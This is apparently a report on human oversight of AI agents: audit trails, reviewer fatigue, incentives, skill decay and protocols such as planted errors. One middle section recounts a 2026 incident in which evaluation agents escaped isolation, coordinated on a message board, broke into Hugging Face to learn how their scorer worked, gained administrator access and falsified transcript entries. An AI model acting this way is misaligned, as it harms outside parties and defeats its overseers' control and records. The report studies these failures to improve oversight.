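The agent's own interface recorded the chat confirmation, which shows only that someone using the account clicked a button. It is therefore weaker evidence of approval than the firm might have expected. Even the permission server can't show what the person understood when approving.

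Zhao assumes that the gateway records accurately and that the agent never logs an action it didn't take. Both assumptions can fail in real systems, so meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Zhao has not tested the method on a working system.

### Who authorised the action?

Developers usually build traces to find out why a program failed or ran slowly, which requires the order of the calls, the errors and the timings. An investigator also needs to know on whose authority the agent made each call. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, note that even when a conventional trace contains every call, it may be impossible to reconstruct which actions took place under a particular delegation. They take this point from earlier work and propose a design to address it, but do not measure how common the problem is.

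Suppose Keller's loan agent passes the credit check to a second agent, which requests the applicant's file from a credit bureau. The fraud department uses the same second agent. If the trace shows only this agent's request, the investigator can't tell which department it was for, and the bank may have had permission for only one of the two purposes. Attaching an identifier for Keller's original request to every later call would fix this, but even tools designed for auditing may not do so. According to Nian and colleagues, Aegis's records identify the program that acted and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the action.

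### When another company holds the evidence

The bank has to answer the applicant's complaint, but it probably did not build the whole system. It may have bought the loan software from one company, which rents a language model from another and runs it on a third company's computers. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but they often leave out the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds that turned a score into a decision.

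Suppliers also update their models, so if the bank reruns the May application in July, it may get a different recommendation. Without version records, it can't tell whether the model or the data changed. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, and those may not be enough to reconstruct the decision. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor it appoints, can obtain it. The bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract.

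Even with a complete log, the applicant still needs someone who can question the bank's decision and make the bank correct the mistake. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for ways to do this in 63 public papers, technical documents and governance frameworks about agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 sources, ways to repair a wrong action in only two, and a way to challenge a wrong action in only one. Companies may have procedures that they don't describe in public, so these counts don't show how many lack them. They do suggest that developers write much more about recording actions than about correcting them.

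### The privacy cost of recording everything

The bank could try to avoid gaps by recording as much as possible. Kainan and Hershman recommend session logs that include the prompts, the model's reasoning and the result of every tool call. For a loan application, those results include bank statements, which may show payments to a clinic or a divorce lawyer. The log would then contain a second copy of the applicant's most sensitive data, which engineers and auditors could read even though they have no part in deciding her loan.

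Employees also lose privacy. The eleven seconds in Keller's entry are valuable evidence about one refusal, but the same timestamps let her manager time everything she does. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who may read it and how long the organisation keeps it. The log can store a hash of the refusal letter instead of its text, and an investigator who gets the letter from the applicant can still confirm that it is the one the agent sent. Hashes protect short values poorly, though. Anyone can hash every debt figure from €0 to €100,000 and see which one matches, unless the bank mixes in a secret value first.

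Recording less also means deciding in advance which questions matter. If the bank had left the dates of credit files out of its log to save space, the investigator in July would have had no sign that the debt figure was out of date.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

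The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The date of Hugging Face's reconstruction comes from a blog post by Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Action | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server |
| Around 26 May | Warning | An internal team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Warning | Staff trace a security alert to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
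| 5 July | Warning | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Action | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Action | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | Detection | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
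| 20 July | Detection | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 27 July | Reconstruction | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | Reconstruction | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week after it ended. The two detailed reports came out more than five weeks after that, too late to protect Hugging Face in July.

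Detection did help OpenAI contain the agents' activity in its own systems, which was still going on when the alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents obtained more credentials and created a new administrator account.

The warnings before the break-in are more troubling than the delay after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others. By 27 June, staff had connected the alert to the right evaluation and knew that its agents were using the server as a message board. In terms of the five links between an error and its correction, someone had recorded and looked at the evidence, but the people responsible did not recognise its significance or act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have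 responded faster to some early signals. More detailed logs might not have changed the advice to let the evaluation run.

### What the records made possible afterwards

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The previous day's alert had given no sign that the two incidents were connected. The companies found the connection by comparing evidence that each had collected separately, much as Zhao's auditor compares an agent's log with a mail gateway's.

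The records also helped explain the agents' behaviour. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. METR also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Developers can use this finding to design safer tests, although it came too late to help Hugging Face.

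However, METR estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events. About 7% of them contained at least one false entry, in which an agent had made it look as though it ran a different command. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because they were already false when they were recorded.

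METR also could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted messages on the message board. The agents had gained administrator access to the server a week before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and they regained it on 19 July. A chain might have let investigators test for later changes, if someone had kept regular checkpoints out of the agents' reach. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its contents.

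The independent account is also narrow. OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. METR examined the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of what staff knew and decided after the earlier alerts comes from OpenAI.

### Who reads 70,000 messages?

METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. One person working full time would need more than 14 weeks (about 580 hours) to read them at 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds is optimistic, since about 6,000 of the items were files and many messages made little sense without their context.

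The agents produced all this in a little over five days. Five people reading around the clock could have kept up with the messages, if they had known which ones to read and understood them, but not with the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. A transcript of two million tokens would take about 100 hours to read, so 1,300 of that length would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

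METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These AI agents searched the transcripts, matched each message to the agents that wrote and read it, and picked out passages for people to check. METR thinks its team could not have done the investigation in its six days at OpenAI without them. The preliminary investigation still left many questions open, and according to The Decoder, METR thinks a full one could take weeks or months.

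The AI analysts also made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which also needed checking. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one account did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious. For this work, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

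The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. An organisation that plans to rely on AI to read its logs should find out before an incident whether the model's safety filters will allow it.

Automated triage is most valuable if it works while there is still time to act. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. According to METR, these tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents,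 staff would have 200 false alarms to clear, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued even after OpenAI staff had traced a genuine alert to its source. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

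## Which failures of oversight can no interface repair?

Overseers can fail even with accurate information in front of them, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the evaluation continue after tracing the alert. Even if the bank perfected its review screen, so that the paid-off car loan appeared beside the payment that cleared it, the reviewer might still confirm the refusal. She may have only a few seconds for the file, or no power to stop the letter. Objecting may cost her a bonus. Three hours into her shift, she may no longer take in what she reads, and after a year of confirming recommendations she may have lost the skill to assess a loan herself.

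### Too little time for each case

If a proper check takes four minutes, a reviewer who works seven hours a day can do 105. If the bank sends her 240 files a day, she can check 44% of them properly or give every file less than two minutes.

One real example is NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages nursing-home care for health insurers in the United States. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it in 2023 for the news site STAT, in stories reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week. For each patient, the case manager had to gather documents, hold meetings and try to speak to the patient or family. The case manager called doing all of this correctly "impossible".

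Another insurer, Cigna, is contesting a lawsuit over much faster reviews. The complaint alleges that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. A doctor can't read a medical record in a second, so a signature given at that speed adds nothing to claims that a simple rule can settle and leaves the rest unreviewed.

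Neither example measures how many errors the lack of time caused. But better information may not save time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three displays on agents' finished answers, and people did best with the one that took them longest.

### No authority to stop the system

An overseer can know what is wrong and still lack the power to change it, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power. NaviHealth's case managers assembled the medical records and could recommend more care, but a physician made the final decision. STAT reports that in 2021, employees in at least two states noticed that seriously ill patients were losing coverage even though staff had marked them as not ready to leave. Two of the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care.

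When staff complained about a physician who repeatedly overturned their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". On that account, staff who had read the file had no power to decide the case and could be overruled by a physician who may not have read it. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

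People can also have the power to reverse a decision but not to change the process that produced it. Gloria Bent won two appeals after NaviHealth stopped paying for her husband's rehabilitation from brain surgery. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and it stood. The loan reviewer would be in a similar position if she could overturn a refusal but couldn't make the bank stop using out-of-date credit files. She would have to catch the same error in every file it affected.

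### Incentives to agree: the nH Predict case

NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with six million earlier patients. Several former employees told STAT that they found it helpful. They objected to its use after UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020, when managers began treating the estimate as a discharge date that staff had to meet.

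Internal documents that STAT obtained show that case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to patients as a group. For a case manager with 27 patients estimated at 17 days each, or 459 days in total, the 2022 target allowed about 14 extra days, and the 2023 target fewer than five. If one patient needed another week of antibiotics in 2023, the case manager would have to get other patients out early or miss the target.

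A simple rule shows why better information cannot solve this. A reviewer who considers only what is at stake for her will object when

p × V > K

where p is how likely she thinks the output is to be wrong, V is what correcting a wrong output is worth to her, and K is what objecting costs her. An explanation can raise p, but never above 1. If K is larger than V, she will accept an output that she knows is wrong. Case managers cared about their patients, so V was not zero, and some described having to choose between their job performance and their conscience. One of them, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

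UnitedHealth disputes much of this account, and patients and their families are suing the company in Minnesota. The claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Who makes it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had a 1% target in 2023 | STAT, from internal documents | NaviHealth acknowledges the target but describes it as company-wide and one of several measures |
| Staff who missed the target risked dismissal | Former employees | NaviHealth says it does not judge staff on this measure alone |
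| UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors to decide coverage | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| Over 90% of appeals against denied claims succeed | The plaintiffs | Allegation |
| Denials of claims for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | US Senate investigators | Finding of a Senate staff report, which the court cites |

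The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims go ahead. Both depend on UnitedHealth's statement to customers that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The judge had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling does not establish them.

In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents from its internal AI review board and documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who make recommendations about this care. The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September, so the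 case was still some way from trial.

The 90% figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, though some commentators quote it as the algorithm's error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The Senate finding covers many more decisions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the targets, which STAT documented only for 2022 and 2023. The best-supported claim is that the 1% target existed, since NaviHealth acknowledges it. UnitedHealth says it is false that NaviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care, and the number of patients who lost care because of the target is unknown.

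### Attention that fades

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A traditional remedy was to make operators write down readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

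The half-hour limit came from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, prompted by concern that radar operators missed signals on long watches. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later ones, although every double step was in plain view.

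People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures of cluttered objects for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that rarity mainly made people require more evidence before reporting a target.

As an AI becomes more accurate, its overseer gets closer to that second condition. At Wolfe's rates, an AI that is wrong in half of 1,000 cases makes 500 errors, of which the overseer misses 35. An AI that is wrong in 1% of them makes ten errors, of which the overseer misses three. The more accurate AI is still much safer, but an organisation that had measured its overseers' miss rate on the first system would expect them to miss fewer than one of those ten errors.

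These experiments used dull tasks with nothing at stake, and a loan file is more interesting than a blank dial, so we shouldn't expect the same percentages at a bank. The general pattern, that people miss a larger share of errors as time passes and as errors become rarer, is more likely to apply there.

Approval fatigue instead affects overseers who have plenty to do. When an agent keeps asking for permission and nearly every request deserves a yes, they get used to giving one. This may be why Anthropic's paid testers were worse at rejecting a dangerous command in longer sessions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a slower version called calibration debt. Each satisfactory result makes a person rely on the system a little more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The paper has no new data to test the idea. Mitchell and colleagues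 add that developers often train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could also affect future models.

### Skill that decays

Bainbridge's other irony concerns skill. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who only monitors gradually becomes less able to do the job by hand. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

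Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. Doctors used the AI for only some of the later examinations, so the researchers could see how well doctors performed without it.

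| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

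The observational study did not assign patients or doctors to AI at random. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, in ways that age and sex do not capture. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. In the last row, doctors with AI found adenomas less often than doctors without it had a few months before. AI normally increases detection, so something besides a loss of skill had probably changed.

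Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost a habit, such as searching actively, because they had come to expect the AI to mark suspicious areas. A habit might return faster than a skill. The study also measured only how well doctors worked without AI, not how often they noticed its mistakes. It makes the worry about overseers' skills more credible, but a randomised trial would be much stronger evidence.

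New employees have a different problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who learn a task with AI may never build the foundations that experts rely on. A loan officer who has assessed 5,000 applications can become rusty, but one who joined after the bank automated its assessments never learned the skill.

### How far can a better interface help?

A defender of tooling can reply that software has more to offer than information. It can reduce the number of cases a person sees, warn her when she is tired, and hold an action until she has approved it. This helps with all five failures, but not equally:

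| Failure | What software can do | What someone else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Settle routine cases and gather the evidence for the rest | Let reviewers use the time saved to check more carefully |
| No authority | Hold the letter until the reviewer decides, and record every objection that managers overrule | Give her the right to decide, and act on faults that affect many files |
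| Incentives to agree | Show when objections fall after a new target comes in | Change the target |
| Fading attention | Make rare problems stand out, and notice when approvals speed up | Provide a replacement, or accept a slower queue |
| Decaying skill | Ask for her own assessment before showing the AI's, and track her results | Pay for the extra time |

The reply is strongest when the problem is a shortage of time. If software reliably settled 180 of the 240 files, the reviewer would have seven minutes for each of the remaining 60. But she would depend on the software to pick the right 60, and she would never see a mistake among the other 180.

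An interface can only partly repair failures of attention. A program can easily detect that a reviewer has approved her last 30 files in two seconds each, but it can't make her alert again, and if she knows about the warning, she can wait ten seconds before clicking. Sending her fewer requests should ease approval fatigue, but if nearly all of them are still safe, she may keep approving them out of habit.

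Software can delay reviewers' loss of skill by making them practise, but practice takes time, and organisations usually buy AI systems to save time.

Authority and incentives are the hardest to change with software, because an organisation's managers decide both. Better records can make the incentive problem worse. STAT describes a NaviHealth presentation that showed how case managers had performed against the 1% target each month and how many patients they managed per day. NaviHealth also required staff to log each conversation with patients and clinicians, and managers audited the logs. More detailed monitoring would have made it easier to find a case manager who kept extending patients' stays. Executives could have used the same data to recognise that a target was harmful, but only if they were willing to look for that.

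### Green on false security and misplaced blame

If reviewers often fail for reasons they don't control, requiring one may do harm as well as too little good. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by promising that a person will check its output. When the system harms someone, blame shifts to that person from those who built the algorithm and chose to use it.

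UnitedHealth's public defence is the kind of reassurance Green distrusts. The company told STAT that medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria. Even if that is true, the directors may not have had enough time to read the files, or any reason to disagree with the algorithm.

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the people harmed, who often bear it today.

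At the bank, such a test would need to reproduce real working conditions. Reviewers who catch 45 of 50 wrong recommendations on a quiet morning might catch only 20 late in the day, under the usual quota and with a bonus for closing files. Only the second figure would measure how well the bank's oversight works in practice. A test in the first month would also miss any later loss of skill.

Green's argument doesn't require a bank to dismiss a reviewer who catches only 20 of 50 wrong refusals. Those 20 applicants would be worse off without her. His argument applies when the bank would not have adopted the system without the promise of human review, since the promise then helped cause all 50 errors. His proposal is harder to apply to business than to government. A bank can test its reviewers, but it has no electorate to approve its software, so a regulator would have to approve it instead.

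### What financial regulators said in 2026

Some financial regulators now share part of this view. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported on 21 May that regulators consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process that uses generative AI, as they would for a process without AI. Alexander attributes this emphasis on overall accountability to executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In another version of the article, Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, appears in place of the FSB.

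Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point about agents on 30 June. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. She suggested that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports. The Bank is also considering controls that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. CNA also reports that the FSB warned in June that agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

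None of these officials proposed removing people from oversight, and some of the Bank's advisers still see a use for human oversight. In February, members of its AI Consortium noted that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). But in June, one of the group's workshops listed a human in the loop among the features that can make generative AI explainable and transparent, according to the minutes of that meeting. The workshop also listed adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and auditable records of decisions.

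The regulators' approach requires less of firms than Green's, because it makes an executive responsible for a process without requiring anyone to prove beforehand that its oversight works. But it puts responsibility on someone with the power to change the conditions of review. An executive who is answerable for wrongful refusals has both the power and a reason to lower a loan reviewer's quota or rewrite her bonus scheme, which the reviewer can't do herself.

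## Which organisational protocols help, and how good is the evidence?

An executive who wants better loan reviews can choose from many measures. Mitchell and colleagues sort them into six categories and divide the work between developers and deployers. The table's examples apply these categories to the bank.

| Category | Who acts | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Developer | The reviewer records her own view before the recommendation appears |
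| Decision design | Developer | The agent reads files freely but stops before sending a letter |
| Behavioural monitoring | Both | Software plants known errors among the files and counts how many she catches |
| Training and exercises | Deployer | She regularly assesses applications without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Deployer | She changes to other work before her attention fades |
| Role design | Deployer | Nobody reviews a letter that they would benefit from approving |

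The deployer's measures are organisational protocols, meaning rules about who reviews, what time, authority, training and incentives reviewers have, and how the organisation checks their reviews. Some of the developer's measures need a protocol too. For example, software can prompt a reviewer for her own view first, but managers have to give her time to form one.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, planted errors and audits keep working even when a reviewer doesn't notice that her judgement has slipped. But they wrote a position paper and didn't test any of these measures. Some of the measures they list are their own proposals, such as tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The evidence has to come from other studies, many of which involved people who were not overseeing an AI.

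### Deciding before the AI answers

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* describes one of the best-known tests of such designs with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to remove.

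Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence when this was low. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion and explanation. Another condition had no AI. The table shows how well participants did on the first half of the task, which was choosing what to remove.

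| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and people found the right ingredient about three times as often, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, apparently because people with forcing rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Judging from the averages, they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once.

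A rough signal detection calculation from these averages puts sensitivity (d′) at about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it. Forcing therefore appears to have made people somewhat more discerning, and they also became more willing to object. But a sensitivity of 0.5 is still low, well below the 1.53 of the wary loan reviewer described earlier.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. A bank can't conclude from this study that recording a view first works better than a 30-second delay, which takes far less of a reviewer's time. But recording a view also produces data for later analysis, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The bank can count how often reviewers abandoned a correct first view after seeing a wrong recommendation.

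Participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less on average. The evidence of a trade-off is mainly correlational: people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who enjoy it less. The first group got the whole replacement right in 11% of the meals where the AI was wrong, up from 2% without forcing. In the second group, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant, but both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier first half of the task.

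### Asking questions about an agent's plan

AI agents often present a plan before they start work, and a reviewer may approve it because it sounds sensible. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan would make people more critical. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers put an error into three of the plans, such as a missing step in a plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting.

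One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed at a particular step. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

People asked to consider assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people asked to consider what might change accepted it most often. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who were asked no question. The abstract's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" should therefore be read cautiously, because a bank needs to know whether asking the question works better than asking nothing.

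A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. It found that the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback relative to no question. It also found higher odds of accurate feedback on the tasks with errors, although participants had done worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted inaccurate feedback as accurate, in which case the question helped. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment can't show whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

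Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, but the people who answered it accepted the most flawed work, so popularity may be a poor guide to choosing protocols. Answering both questions brought no clear extra benefit.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Airports have long tested the screeners who check bags for rare threats. In a technique called threat image projection, X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows her whether the image was a test. The technique measures performance and is also meant to keep screeners alert by showing them threats more often.

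In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the resulting scores are reliable and valid. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners inspected at a European airport over four years. The machines added an image to 2.9% of bags.

Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. At a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% is error, for instance because some screeners happened to get easier images. Reliability rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

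r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

r₁ is the present reliability, and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many images. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted the airport's data, and that about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 when the average hit rate was below 90%. If nearly everyone catches nearly everything, most of the remaining difference between screeners is luck. They cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 386.

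The scores also predicted who would do well in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted images measure something useful, but it comes from baggage screening and doesn't show that planting images makes screeners better.

A bank would need to address two weaknesses in the method. First, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that planted images sometimes look unrealistic. Screeners might therefore learn to recognise them. Second, the usual score counts only hits, so a screener who flagged every bag would get full marks.

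Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands shows that the same approach can work with AI agents. One planted command per tester is enough to estimate how a large group performs, but it provides almost no information about any one tester.

### Do breaks and rotation keep people alert?

According to CASRA (2023), a Swiss security research centre, EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they must take a ten-minute break or rotate to a different task. Studies of screening itself give this limit less support than do laboratory studies in which people's attention faded within half an hour.

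*Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes a simulation in which one group of screeners took ten-minute breaks after 20 minutes of work and another worked for an hour without stopping. Performance did not decline in either group. Breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a four-month field study of X-ray screeners, gives similar grounds for flexibility. According to CASRA's summary, screeners inspected images for up to an hour, and sessions of 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if they could stop early when their concentration waned.

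These two results suggest that an organisation should test a time limit before adopting it, though neither shows that a person can review all day without rest. Screeners also have more varied work than someone watching a blank dial, because they look at a new bag every few seconds. If the bank copied the airport rule and gave its reviewer ten minutes off after every 20, she would lose a third of her reviewing time. With ten minutes off after every 40, she would lose a fifth. Rotation would waste less of her time if she has other useful work, such as telephoning applicants, and permission to stop early may be more useful than either schedule.

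### Adding a second reviewer

Field evidence on second reviewers comes from medicine, where many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies of this practice in 2008. When a third reader or a panel settled disagreements, double reading was more accurate than single reading. It raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recalling a woman for more tests by 4% to 8%.

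A second reader adds less than simple arithmetic might suggest, because readers tend to miss the same difficult cases. If their misses were independent, two radiologists who each find 80% of cancers would together find 96%, a fifth more than one alone. Two loan officers would also tend to miss the same errors, especially if both trusted the same credit file.

A second reader for every case doubles the work, but an organisation can use second readers only for selected cases. Kristina Lång and colleagues tested this in a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, in which an AI sorted mammograms by risk and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. In the first results, from 2023, this approach detected at least as many cancers as standard double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The AI helped people decide where to look, and the radiologists were not there to catch its mistakes, so the trial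 supports selective second reading more than any method of overseeing AI.

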